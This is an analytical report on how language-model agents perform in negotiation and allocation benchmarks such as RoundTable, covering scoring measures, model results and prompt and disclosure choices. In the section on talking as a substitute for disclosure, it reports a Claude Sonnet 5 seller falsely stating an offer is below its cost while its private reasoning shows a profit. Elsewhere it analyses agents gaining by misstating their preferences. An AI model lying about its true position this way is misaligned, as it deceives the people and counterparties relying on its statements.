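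An impossibility theorem gives little information about the size of the loss, which could be small in RoundTable. Suppose a neutral program asked each agent for its weights and divided the goods as a market with equal holdings would. If all three agents are honest, each gets a utility of 52.8. If one agent claims a weight of about 0.57 on its favourite good instead of 0.8, it appears to value the other goods more than it does and receives more of them. Its utility rises to 56.6, while the others fall to 49.1 each. If every agent misreports in the way that is best for it given what the others do, each claims a weight of about 0.64. Each then receives 64 units of its favourite good and 18 of each other good, for a utility of 49.6. All three are worse off than if they had been honest, but the group still reaches 94 percent of the optimum.

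This result assumes that a program does the dividing and that the agents misreport skilfully. Agents who talk freely could do worse, for instance by holding out for better terms until time runs out. But a group that scores 80 percent in RoundTable has lost more than it would through this kind of lying.

### How language models do when they trade

Recent models can perform worse in a real market than the theory of market prices suggests. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers of a single good. Each trader knew only its own value or cost and was told to maximise its profit. With perfect trading, six units would sell at about 2 dollars each. The researchers measured the share of the possible gains that the traders captured in each of five rounds.

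Markets of GPT-5.4 agents captured between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the round, and markets of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents between 58 and 83 percent. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, improving from 79 to 91 percent. GPT-5.4 agents often failed to trade at all because they kept improving their offers by a cent at a time and ran out of turns before buyers' and sellers' offers met. Struski and colleagues point out that they did not design the study to test the effect of model size, so the smaller model's lead may not generalise.

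That game has money and no conversation, and a trader that waits too long gets nothing. In RoundTable the last approved allocation stands, so an agent should lose less by holding out. In both settings, the danger is that agents refuse a deal they recognise would benefit them because they hope for a better one.

The chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues is closer to RoundTable. It has three players and several goods, but players own chips from the start and utilities are additive. Qian and colleagues tested human players, language models and "Bayesian" agents, which are conventional programs written for this game. The Bayesian agents estimate which trades the others might accept and update these estimates after every acceptance or refusal.

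| Average share of the best possible gain | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The language models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison of bargaining styles is more useful. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o's accepted offers gave away about 1.8 chips for each chip requested and earned it 44 cents on average. Humans traded nearly one for one and earned 1.21 dollars, while the Bayesian agents earned 3.17 dollars. The Bayesian agents asked for the most and were often refused, but their groups still had the highest totals.

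Selfish proposals need not reduce the group's total. The Bayesian agents made greedy proposals, but they accepted any profitable offer and learned from refusals. GPT-4o was generous and often committed its chips too early, so it couldn't take better trades later. In RoundTable, too, a low total could come from agents that accept the first reasonable proposal as easily as from agents that demand too much.

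### Whether the agents are selfish at all

Everything so far assumes that an agent told to maximise its own utility will try to do so. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that this depends heavily on the prompt. Their agents, running Google's Gemini Pro, played two games in which each player's choice affects the others' profits. When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled into the Nash equilibrium. When they had many rounds ahead and the prompt presented the game as one where everybody could gain, they moved toward the best joint outcome.

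In one game, two firms choose how much to produce, and the more either produces, the less each unit earns for both. Each agent started at the selfish level of 5 units, for a profit of 25. One agent cut back to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75, the best joint choice, for a profit of about 28 each. Yao and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that fairness plays a central role.

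Self-interest could explain much of this. Both agents gained from cutting back as long as the other reciprocated, and one returned to its selfish best response in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. The prompts also helped. The prompt printed for the other game, where agents bid for a shared resource, included an explanation that everyone would profit if they all bid less, along with advice to bid low to signal cooperation and to punish anyone who took advantage. RoundTable's prompt only describes the task as a collaboration, which is a much weaker hint.

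When one agent valued the good much more than the other, cooperation broke down abruptly and both played selfishly. RoundTable agents have different preferences, but no agent gains more than another from the joint optimum, so such a breakdown seems less likely there. It would be a greater concern in the version where one agent's utility counts double.

Yao and colleagues also found, and this may matter more for RoundTable, that agents that didn't know their opponents' payoffs assumed these resembled their own. In RoundTable this assumption is wrong in the most harmful way, because an agent that thinks everyone shares its favourite will see the even split as the best the group can do. Unlike the agents in their games, RoundTable agents can correct the mistake by asking the others what they prefer.

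A concern for fairness could move a RoundTable group toward its goal or away from it. Agents that want everyone to have equal utility may accept 80/10/10, while agents that want everyone to have the same quantities will stop at the even split and lose more than a third of the available total. In *RoundTable*, gpt-4o-mini agents voting by majority rule proposed allocations that improved on their own current position in only 24 percent of rounds. This measure counts repeating a proposal that had already passed as a failure to improve, so it overstates how often agents neglected their own interests. Still, 24 percent is low enough that one shouldn't assume the agents pursued their own utility effectively, whatever their instructions.

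## Scoring a run against the right baselines

Three agents who divide everything equally reach 63 percent of the optimum without learning anything about each other. A group that reaches 64 percent is therefore only one point better than an equal split, although its score looks impressive when measured from zero. *RoundTable* also reports four other measures, each of which needs to be interpreted with some care.

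### The five measures

A made-up run of ten rounds shows how the measures work. Three agents fail to agree in the first two rounds. In round three they approve the even split. In round six they replace it with the allocation below, which they keep to the end.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 54.5 |
| Agent 2 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 46.8 |
| Agent 3 | 15 | 20 | 60 | 46.8 |

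The share of the optimum is $U/U_{max}$, where $U$ is the total utility of the final allocation and $U_{max}$ is the highest total possible. Here it is 148.1 out of 158.3, or 93.5 percent. This share doesn't reflect how the goods were divided among the agents or how long the group took.

The cumulative score, which RoundTable calls AUC for "area under the curve", follows the share of the optimum over the first $n$ rounds:

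$$AUC@n=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{U_r}{U_{max}}$$

The paper prints the cumulative score as a sum, but ten good rounds would add up to several hundred percent, and the reported values are all below 100, so they must be averages per round. The example has two rounds at 0, three at 63.2 percent and five at 93.5 percent, which average 65.7 percent. A group that approved a mediocre allocation in round one and never improved on it could get the same score. The agents gain nothing from agreeing early, since only the allocation after round ten counts. The cumulative score is more useful to an experimenter who pays for every round or might have to stop early.

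Fairness is the lowest utility in the group divided by the highest, after the last round:

$$\text{fairness}=\frac{u_{min}}{u_{max}}$$

In the example, the fairness ratio is 46.8 divided by 54.5, or 86 percent. It is 100 percent at both the even split and the joint optimum, so a group can score high on fairness without doing well. If the agents never agree, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the experimenter has to decide how to handle the run. Under unanimous voting, groups averaged 88 percent on fairness but only 48 percent of the optimum, which suggests that Cho and colleagues left stalled runs out of the fairness average or counted them as fair.

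Rationality is the share of proposals that would give the proposer more than the current allocation does. For $K$ agents and ten rounds, with $p_{i,r}$ for agent $i$'s proposal in round $r$ and $x_{r-1}$ for the allocation in force before it:

$$\text{rationality}=\frac{1}{10K}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{u_i(p_{i,r})>u_i(x_{r-1})\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. If all three agents propose an improvement in rounds one, two, three and six, and repeat the approved allocation in the other rounds, then 12 of the 30 proposals count and rationality is 40 percent.

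This is a strange measure of rationality, because it falls once the group has a good allocation. At the joint optimum, an agent can improve its own position only by taking something from another agent. A group that finds the optimum in round one and stops there scores 10 percent, while a group whose members each demand the entire stock in every round, and so never agree, scores 100 percent. Cho and colleagues intended the measure to catch agents who propose less for themselves than they already have, which is a real mistake, but it also penalizes agents for repeating an approved proposal. Reporting how many proposals were better, equal or worse for the proposer would solve this.

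Rigidity is the share of rounds in which the group's total utility stays the same:

$$\text{rigidity}=\frac{\text{number of rounds with the same total as the round before}}{10}$$

The total changes only in rounds three and six of the example, so rigidity is 80 percent. The formula compares totals instead of allocations, so rigidity would stay the same if agent 2 took over agent 1's privileged position. Rounds before the first agreement also count as unchanged, so a group that never agrees gets 100 percent, while one that finds the optimum immediately and keeps it gets 90 percent.

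### The share of the gap that a group closes

A better starting point than zero is the total under the even split, $U_{even}$. The share of the gap closed is then:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{U-U_{even}}{U_{max}-U_{even}}$$

The score is the share of the gap between the even split and the joint optimum that a run closes, so the even split scores 0 percent and the joint optimum scores 100 percent. The made-up run reaches 93.5 percent of the optimum, which gives it a score of 82 percent.

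Two other allocations help in interpreting the scores. Dividing each good at random, with every possible division equally likely, would give an average total of 56 percent of the optimum. That is worse than the even split, and it scores minus 18 percent of the gap between the even split and the optimum. Giving each agent half of its favourite good and a quarter of each other good would close 52 percent of the gap. This rule requires knowing each agent's favourite good, but no calculation.

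The scale has drawbacks. With three agents, one percentage point on the original scale becomes 2.7 points on this one, so random variation between runs looks larger. A run that ends without agreement scores minus 171 percent, which can lower an average sharply. An allocation that gives everything to one agent scores 0 percent, the same as the even split, because their totals are equal, so the score needs to be read together with a measure of fairness.

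The scale also depends on the right preference weights. One version of *RoundTable* prints the smaller exponents of the main economy as 0.2 divided by three, which would put the even split at 57.7 percent of the optimum. The results fit 0.2 divided by two much better, since groups of gpt-3.5-turbo agents, which shared the goods almost equally, reached 63.4 percent of the optimum after five rounds, with a standard error of only 0.35.

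### Results by model

Cho and colleagues compared five models in groups of three under majority voting. The gap figures in the table are this report's calculations, and the other columns come from *RoundTable*.

| Model | Share of the optimum | Gap closed | AUC@10 | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 64.1% | 2.5% | 61.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 73.8% | 29% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 78.2% | 41% | 76.2% | 58.4% |
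| gpt-4o | 91.0% | 76% | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 96.7% | 91% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The order of the models is the same on both scales, but the gaps between them look very different. *RoundTable* cites the final scores of the two weakest models as evidence that collaboration works even with weak models. This is wrong for gpt-3.5-turbo, whose groups ended with almost equal utilities and almost exactly the total of an even split, so ten rounds of talk gained them almost nothing. Their total still changed in more than half of the rounds, so they must have been moving from one near-equal division to another.

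For Llama-3.1-8b, the paper's text gives a final score of 80 percent, while its table gives 73.8. The model's rationality of 3.8 percent doesn't show that a single agent would mostly fail at the task, as the text suggests. If one agent makes one good proposal, the group approves it, and nobody asks for more, then one proposal in 30, or 3.3 percent, counts as rational. The model's rigidity of 86 percent is what one would expect if many runs went roughly like this.

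Groups of gpt-4o-mini agents did worse than the simple rule of giving each agent half of its favourite good and a quarter of the others. They also had the lowest fairness of the five. Low fairness doesn't explain the shortfall by itself, because unequal shares can go with a high total, but it shows that these agents weren't just dividing things equally.

A score like gpt-4o's 91 percent could come about in at least two ways. The agents could make the right kind of trades but too few of them. If each ends up with 60 units of its favourite good and 20 of each of the others, the group reaches 91.3 percent with perfect fairness. Alternatively, one agent could take as much as possible while leaving the other two with only the value of an equal share, in which case the group reaches 91.8 percent with 42 percent fairness. Fairness for gpt-4o averaged 74 percent, so its groups probably lost something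 both to incomplete trading and to uneven deals.

Whether gpt-4o or gpt-4o-mini scores higher depends on how many rounds are counted. Over the first three rounds, gpt-4o averaged 57.5 percent of the optimum and gpt-4o-mini 66.6 percent, so an experimenter who stopped there would have picked gpt-4o-mini. Over all ten rounds, gpt-4o was slightly ahead, and its final allocations were much better.

### Groups of three, four and five

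*RoundTable* also varied the number of agents, always using gpt-4o-mini and as many goods as agents. The three-agent figure differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a separate set of 100 runs.

| Agents | Even split as share of the optimum | Share of the optimum reached | Gap closed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 45% | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 51.4% | 65.0% | 28% | 3 of 4 |
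| 5 | 43.5% | 74.6% | 55% | 3 of 5 |

Groups of five closed a larger share of the gap between equal division and the optimum than groups of three did, although Cho and colleagues conclude that quality generally drops as groups grow. Groups of five reached 74.6 percent of the optimum, compared with 79.6 percent for groups of three, but equal division leaves five agents much further from their optimum, so they had to gain more from trading to reach that score.

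Neither reading is very secure, because the difference between three and five agents is only a little over two standard errors on each scale, and the two scales give opposite directions. The reversal would be smaller under the alternative exponents mentioned earlier, with three agents closing 52 percent of the gap and five closing 57 percent. The data clearly don't show that adding agents makes these groups worse at finding gains from trade.

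The dip at four is larger, and Cho and colleagues attribute it to the voting rule. A majority is three votes in a group of four or five, so a proposal can pass with at most one agent against it in the smaller group and two in the larger. This explanation also fits the figures for three agents. The required share of votes rises from 60 percent with five agents to 67 percent with three and 75 percent with four, and the gap closed falls in that order. Three data points are weak evidence, but the idea could easily be tested by keeping four agents and lowering the requirement to two votes, with some rule for ties.

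Stalemates can't explain the whole dip. The standard error for four agents is 2.1 points, which is too small for more than nine of the 100 runs to have ended at zero. Even if nine did, the other 91 would have closed only about 41 percent of the gap on average, still less than the groups of three did. So if the voting requirement caused the dip, it must also have made the agreements worse, perhaps by leaving less time to improve them.

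### Agreement and efficiency

A run without an approved allocation has a total utility of zero, and RoundTable's averages include such runs. A model that usually does well but sometimes fails to agree can therefore get the same average as one that always reaches a mediocre deal.

We can partly infer which models this affected from the standard errors. If even one of gpt-4o-mini's 30 runs had ended at zero, its standard error would have been at least 2.7 points, but the reported figure is 1.6. The same reasoning rules out zeros for gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4o and Llama-3.1-70b. Llama-3.1-8b's standard error is 5.4 points, which would fit three or four runs at zero and an average of 82 to 85 percent for the rest. Those other runs would have closed between 51 and 60 percent of the gap, more than gpt-4o-mini's 41 percent. This is an inference from the spread, and the zeros could also be allocations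 in which every agent took all of its favourite good. But if it is right, the two models failed for different reasons, which readers can't see from the published average.

Albayaydh and Zhao report both averages for their two-agent trading task. With free-form negotiation, Llama-3.1-8b reached 67.8 percent of the optimum over all runs and 75.3 percent over the runs that ended in agreement. An even split in their worked example gets 75 percent, so the first figure looks clearly worse than equal division and the second is about the same. The best result in their experiment came from Llama 4 Scout, whose agents had to follow a fixed format for offers and replies. It averaged 83.5 percent, or roughly a third of the gap. (The values of the goods varied between runs, so these conversions are approximate.)

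Some apparent stalemates may also be errors in the scoring software. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three transcripts that their program had marked as failures in one set of 30 runs. In two of them, the agents had agreed but had not written "ACCEPT" in the way the program required.

More recent models rarely fail to agree, which makes the separate efficiency figure more important. In *AgenticPay*, Liu, Gu and Song (2026) ran buyer and seller agents through 160 negotiations of up to 20 rounds each, over price and other contract terms, such as those of an apartment rental. A revised version of the February 2026 benchmark covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. Depending on the model, between 0.6 and 8.2 percent of the negotiations ran out of time. Yet the agreed contracts captured on average only 57 to 67 percent of the largest possible joint gain, so the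 agreement rate alone overstates how well the agents did.

About 21 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreements came close to the largest joint gain, compared with 14.5 percent of GPT-5.4's. But many of Claude's efficient agreements heavily favoured one side, and 8 to 9 percent of each model's agreements were both efficient and reasonably balanced.

Liu and colleagues also recalculated the average joint gain, scoring a negotiation as zero if it failed or left one side worse off than no deal. This lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's average from 67 to 54 percent. Only 0.6 percent of its negotiations ran out of time, so most of the difference must come from contracts that one side should have refused. RoundTable agents can't make this mistake because they start with nothing. In games where agents own something, these contracts need a separate category. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain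 bargaining, divides lost gains into failed deals, irrational deals and suboptimal terms. Its flagship models lost only 1.11 percentage points, all to suboptimal terms.

Agreement rates and deal quality can even move in opposite directions. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-14B sold goods to GPT-4.1 in cases where a profitable deal existed. After further training on example negotiations, its share of the available gain in completed deals rose from 39 to 58 percent, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97 to 49 percent. Multiplying the two gives an average gain of about 29 percent per negotiation, down from 38 percent before the training.

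### What the 2024 scores can support

Each model's results come from 30 runs at a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model always picks the most likely next token, so much of the variation between runs probably comes from small irregularities in the computation. The standard errors therefore measure how repeatable one particular setup is, not how the scores would change if someone reworded the prompt or gave the agents different tastes.

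Changing the players' preferences or the prompt can greatly affect success rates. In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study in which six parties negotiate over a building project. A run succeeded if the final deal satisfied both parties with a veto and at least five of the six overall. In the main game, Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 percent of runs and GPT-4o mini in 55 percent. In another game with different preferences, Mistral-Small never succeeded, while GPT-4o mini again succeeded in 55 percent. Across 16 versions of the prompt in the main game, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 percent. With only 20 runs per setting, some of this variation is noise, but hardly all of it.

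Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses no language model. Each simulated party in turn adjusts the latest deal in its own favour, one issue at a time in random order, until the deal meets that party's minimum. This program succeeded more often than GPT-4o mini in all four games where they compared the two. A similar baseline for RoundTable, such as scripted agents that propose small swaps and accept any that help them, would help show whether the language models' conversations add much.

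The RoundTable scores are also old. All five models date from 2024, and a search in December 2026 found no rerun of the Cobb-Douglas economy with a 2025 or 2026 model. Some current models capture over 90 percent of the possible gains in simpler trading games, so they would probably do better than gpt-4o-mini in the Cobb-Douglas economy.

The closest follow-up, *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), cites RoundTable but uses a different game. Three agents, all running Qwen3-Next-80B, each represent a group. One requests a plan, another (the proposer) chooses which of four plans to put to a vote, and the plan passes only if all three approve. Two of the plans benefit everyone. The agents agreed on one of those in 6 of 60 games. When the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, they agreed on one in 31 of 60.

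Statistically, that is a large improvement. But as Ali points out, a proposer that picked a plan at random would offer one that benefits everyone half the time. The agents did about as well as chance with the extra information and far worse without it. In every game the requesting agent had asked for a plan that would benefit all three, so a proposer that passed the request on would have offered a good plan in all 60 games.

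## Deciding what the agents are told

Before the first message, the experimenter must decide how much to tell each agent about the others' preferences, and whether to tell the agents that the group is being scored. Cho and colleagues disclosed neither. But they surrounded the agents' selfish instructions with a good deal of cooperative language, so it is hard to be sure how a model interprets its task.

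### The RoundTable prompt

The prompt printed in *RoundTable* has a general part and a part written for the exchange economy. The general part describes the agent as a member of a "recurring collaboration environment" for solving complex problems and sets out the "Collaboration Rules". Before each message, the agent is invited to answer questions, share insights or ask its own questions, and before each proposal it is asked for a "potential solution". The part about the economy lists the agents, the goods and their quantities, and states that the agents will "collaboratively decide" how to distribute the goods, then continues, "Your goal is to maximize your own utility function."

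The cooperative language probably comes from reusing a general prompt. Cho and colleagues also used that prompt for a second task, in which three agents with different data predict how a user will rate a film. Those agents share one objective, so "collaboration" and "solution" fit. In the exchange economy each agent would most like to own everything, so no allocation can give all three what they most want.

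A model could read "collaboratively" as a description of the procedure, since no agent can divide the goods alone, or as a request to be considerate. The prompt doesn't specify which meaning is intended, and an agent doesn't learn whether the others also have selfish goals or whether their tastes differ from its own. The transcripts fit the considerate reading fairly well, since most messages gave or requested information and agents very rarely rejected an idea outright. This is weak evidence, because a selfish agent also has reasons to be polite.

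Erdogan and colleagues removed the ambiguity from their trading game by naming the agent's own utility as its sole objective. Their prompt states that equal quantities, equal gains and quick agreement "are not objectives", and that the other agent's utility matters only for predicting what it will accept. It also explains how to calculate the gain from a trade, recommends comparing many possible trades before making an offer, and warns against accepting the first profitable one. The only such advice in the RoundTable prompt is a request for step-by-step reasoning. The extra advice could therefore account for some of the difference between the two studies' scores.

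*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that deleting the cooperative words from the RoundTable prompt would not be enough. In its experiment, six copies of one model each start with 40 units and can contribute some of them to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone may lose whatever they have kept, with a probability that the researchers vary. When that probability is zero, contributing only wastes units, yet four of the five models tested still contributed. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account", said the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's own goal. Replacing the loaded phrases with plain ones did not reduce the wasted contributions, but adding an opening statement that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered did reduce them for most models.

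Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from paying little at low risk to paying its fair share at high risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they still played the same way whatever the risk. That game differs from RoundTable because it has a target, which encourages an equal split of the burden, and no goods to divide. But it shows that a model can identify the strategy that serves its interest and still not play it. The RoundTable prompt states the selfish goal less forcefully than Huynh and colleagues did, so its agents may not be as selfish as the design assumes.

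Making the agents more selfish could raise or lower the total. In the building-project negotiations repeated by Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, groups did worse when every party was prompted to be greedy than when every party was prompted to be willing to compromise. Yet when only the party representing environmental interests was greedy, two of the models reached more deals. The greedy Bayesian programs in the chip-trading game, described earlier, had the highest totals. An experimenter who wants to compare new models with the 2024 scores should keep the original wording. A second set of runs could add one sentence telling each agent that only its own utility matters, with everything else unchanged.

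### Three levels of disclosure

On preferences, the most useful recent evidence is the trading game of Erdogan and colleagues, published in November 2026. They tested ten models in 90 markets, with two copies of the same model as the traders and up to eight messages in total. Each market has two resources, which can be called X and Y. One agent holds between two and six units of X and one unit of Y, and the other agent holds the reverse. Each agent puts a higher value on the resource that the other has plenty of, so there is always something to gain from trade. Every market was played under each of three disclosure levels:

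| Disclosure level | What each agent saw in the trading game | Equivalent in the Cobb-Douglas economy |
|---|---|---|
| Least | Its own value per unit of each resource | Its own utility function (the RoundTable version) |
| Coarse | Also which resource the other agent values more | Also every other agent's favourite good |
| Full | Also the other agent's exact values | Also every other agent's utility function |

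Both agents always saw both inventories, and they could tell each other anything they liked, true or false.

As mentioned earlier, exact values helped some models and hurt others. The figures are average shares of the largest possible joint gain, and a negotiation without a deal counts as zero:

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
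| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did better with coarse disclosure, while Grok 4.3 did better with full disclosure. The two GPT models whose scores fell were already within three points of the maximum, whereas Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had plenty of room to improve. The results therefore show only that exact values gave some stronger models a reason to depart from a nearly perfect result, not that stronger models are worse at using information.

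Each model played each market once per disclosure level, with low reasoning effort. Small differences between models are weak evidence, but a drop of seven to nine points over 90 markets is less likely to be due to chance.

### How exact values can lower the total

One of the 90 markets works as follows. Agent A holds two units of X and one of Y, and agent B holds one of X and two of Y. A values X at 40 per unit and Y at 60. B values X at 90 and Y at 10. Some possible trades are:

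| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 X | 1 Y | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 X | 2 Y | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| 1 X | 2 Y | 80 | 70 | 150 |

The two-for-two trade has the highest joint gain, but A gains twice as much by giving one unit and getting two. B still gains 70, so it has a reason to accept. If B offers two for two and A counters with one for two, A has made what Erdogan and colleagues call an extractive counteroffer, which raises the proposer's gain but lowers the other side's gain and the joint gain.

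Exact values make this counteroffer much safer because A can see that B would still gain a lot from it. With only a ranking, A would know that B prefers X but not by how much. If B valued X at 60 and Y at 40, giving up two Y for one X would leave it 20 worse off, and it would refuse.

In the markets where B had more to gain from extractive counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol agents made 1.50 of them per negotiation with full disclosure, up from 0.63 with coarse disclosure. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number rose from 0.63 to 1.13. The final division in the GPT-6 Sol games also shifted toward B, whose gain rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum joint gain while A's fell by 22.5 percent. But the number of these counteroffers doesn't predict the joint gain very well. GPT-6 Luna agents also made more of them with full disclosure, in every type of market, and their joint gains rose. Better knowledge seems to have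 improved the offers enough to outweigh the losses from extra haggling.

To separate the two effects, Erdogan and colleagues scored both the deal the agents reached and the best offer either agent made during the negotiation. They counted only offers that left both sides at least as well off as no trade. The gap between the best offer and the deal shows how much value the agents found but failed to keep. With full disclosure, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 agents made better offers and reached better deals.

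In a separate auction game, some models realised far less of the possible gains than their pairings allowed. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same moment, and a program paired the highest bidder with the seller asking the least, and so on. With Claude Opus 5.5 agents, the pairings allowed over 99 percent of the gains under either coarse or full disclosure. But exact values led sellers to ask for more and buyers to offer less, so many bids no longer reached the asking price, and the realised gains fell from 95 to 64 percent. RoundTable agents have ten rounds to correct such a mistake, and they keep the current allocation if a proposal fails, so losses this large seem less likely there once the group has approved a proposal.

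The advantage of coarse disclosure also depends on how the researchers built the two-resource markets. Both agents hold the same number of surplus units, and every unit is worth more to the agent that lacks it. The joint gain is therefore always highest when the agents swap their entire surpluses, one for one. An agent can tell from a ranking alone that an equal swap benefits both sides, and the researchers point this out in the prompt. This leads an agent with a ranking almost directly to the highest joint gain, and exact values can only show it how to claim a larger share.

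Erdogan and colleagues also tested a smaller set of markets with ten resources, where the inventories were less tidy and swapping all the surpluses reached only 43 to 72 percent of the maximum. Full disclosure improved the best offers of all ten models and the final deals of nine. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent, while GPT-6 Sol hardly changed. The larger markets also changed how much an agent could gain at the group's expense, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of resources. It is still plausible that knowing exact preferences helps more when good trades are harder to find.

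### What disclosure would do in RoundTable

The Cobb-Douglas economy lies between these cases. An agent that knows everyone's favourite good knows which way the goods should move, but not how much of each to move. If all three agents had weights of 0.5 on their favourites and 0.25 on the rest, the best division of each good would be 50/25/25. With RoundTable's weights, the best division is 80/10/10, and 50/25/25 reaches only 82.5 percent of the optimum.

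An agent that knows the others' favourites could guess how strongly they prefer them. If it assumes that their preferences are as strong as its own, it will work out the exact joint optimum, because the assumption is true in this economy. Assuming that other players are like oneself leads to an even split when agents know nothing about each other, but to 80/10/10 once they know the favourites. Coarse disclosure should therefore be nearly as useful as full disclosure in the standard economy, and an experimenter would learn little about either from finding no difference between them.

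Agents with different strengths of preference would make a better test of exact disclosure. An agent with a weight of 0.5 on its favourite good should reject a proposal that gives it 80 units of that good and 10 of each other good, because its utility would be 28.3, compared with 33.3 from an even split. An agent with a weight of 0.8 on its own favourite that knew only the rankings might well make that proposal and have no explanation for the refusal. The drawback is that, when strengths of preference are unequal, the allocation with the highest total utility favours the specialists, as in the earlier example of the generalist who ends up with nothing.

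Full disclosure in RoundTable would also make it easier for agents to take advantage of each other. An agent that knows all the utility functions can calculate the least that each of the others would accept over the current allocation. If that allocation is the even split, the agent could propose a deal that gives it nearly all the gains and leaves the others only slightly better off. Even that outcome has 91.8 percent of the highest total, as worked out earlier. The more serious danger is that two agents could use this knowledge to design a deal that shuts out the third. Majority voting allows such a deal, and a two-agent trading game can't test for it.

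Exact information can make the division much less equal even when it doesn't reduce the total. Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of a single item, where any deal creates the same joint gain. With six messages, Grok 4.7 agents reached agreement in 80 percent of negotiations when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and in all of them when they knew each other's exact values. But among the agreements, a measure of equality that is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when one side gets nearly everything fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Sellers with full information got 98.7 percent of the gain if they spoke first and 17.4 percent if the buyer did. RoundTable agents propose simultaneously, so none makes the first offer, but the experimenter should still expect fairness to change with disclosure and should report it.

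For the same reason, all the agents should get the same information unless the experimenter wants to study an unequal start. In the shortest bargaining games, with one offer and one response, informing only the seller increased the seller's share for all ten models when the seller made the offer. With the same advantage but the buyer making the offer, the seller's share stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. Extra information can therefore fail to help an agent that doesn't make the offer.

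### Talking as a substitute for disclosure

Agents can learn each other's preferences by asking. When Erdogan and colleagues extended the trading conversations from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's joint gain rose by 30.6 percentage points if the agents had started with only their own values, but by only 2.8 points if they had started with full information. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern, but GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not. The experiment used only six markets, so the individual figures are rough. It suggests that disclosure would matter most in the first few rounds of a ten-round RoundTable run, so an experimenter should expect a larger effect after three rounds than after ten.

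Asking works only if the answers are honest. In one negotiation over a single item, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 received an offer of 25 and replied that this was below its cost, while noting in its private reasoning that the offer would earn it 2.6. The buyer, running GPT-5.1, concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and offered no more than 26. The seller refused that too, and both ended with nothing. Full disclosure would have made the lie pointless. It also removes the private values on which Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result depends.

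An agent in RoundTable can lie about its tastes, and the earlier calculation with a neutral program showed that it could gain by understating how much it likes its favourite good. The prompt doesn't mention such lies or warn against them. Showing everyone's utility function in the prompt would rule them out, and comparing the results with the usual version would show how much the group loses because agents lie or fail to ask. Sharing this information probably wouldn't close the whole gap. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested full transparency in another resource game and concluded that missing information alone did not explain why pairs of agents fell short.

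### When someone is working for the total

In one condition, Erdogan and colleagues added a third copy of the model as a mediator and told it to maximise the two traders' joint gain. The mediator proposed one trade, each trader privately accepted or rejected it, and the trade took place only if both accepted. The researchers compared this with ordinary negotiation in the 30 markets where agent B had more opportunity to extract.

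With the four models tested, traders negotiating directly did better when they had only rankings, while the mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum. With less information, the mediator did worse than direct negotiation because it had to propose a trade without being able to ask questions.

The natural interpretation is that an agent whose goal is the highest total gains nothing from extraction, so it can use exact values to raise the total. But the mediator also had a different prompt and procedure, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its goal. RoundTable has no mediator, so the closest equivalent is to give the group's goal to the three agents themselves. An experiment on a different task shows that this can go badly.

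### Ten agents told to maximise the group's revenue

In the information-sharing game, Yadav and colleagues told ten agents that their goal was "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and that they should cooperate to achieve it. At the start, 100 pieces of information are spread among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory shows who has what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit any task for which it has all four pieces, with no limit on the number of actions. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps its own copy.

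The best policy is simply to ask for what is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit at once. A program that followed it completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of o3 completed only 17 percent as many, while groups of the smaller, less capable o3-mini completed 50 percent.

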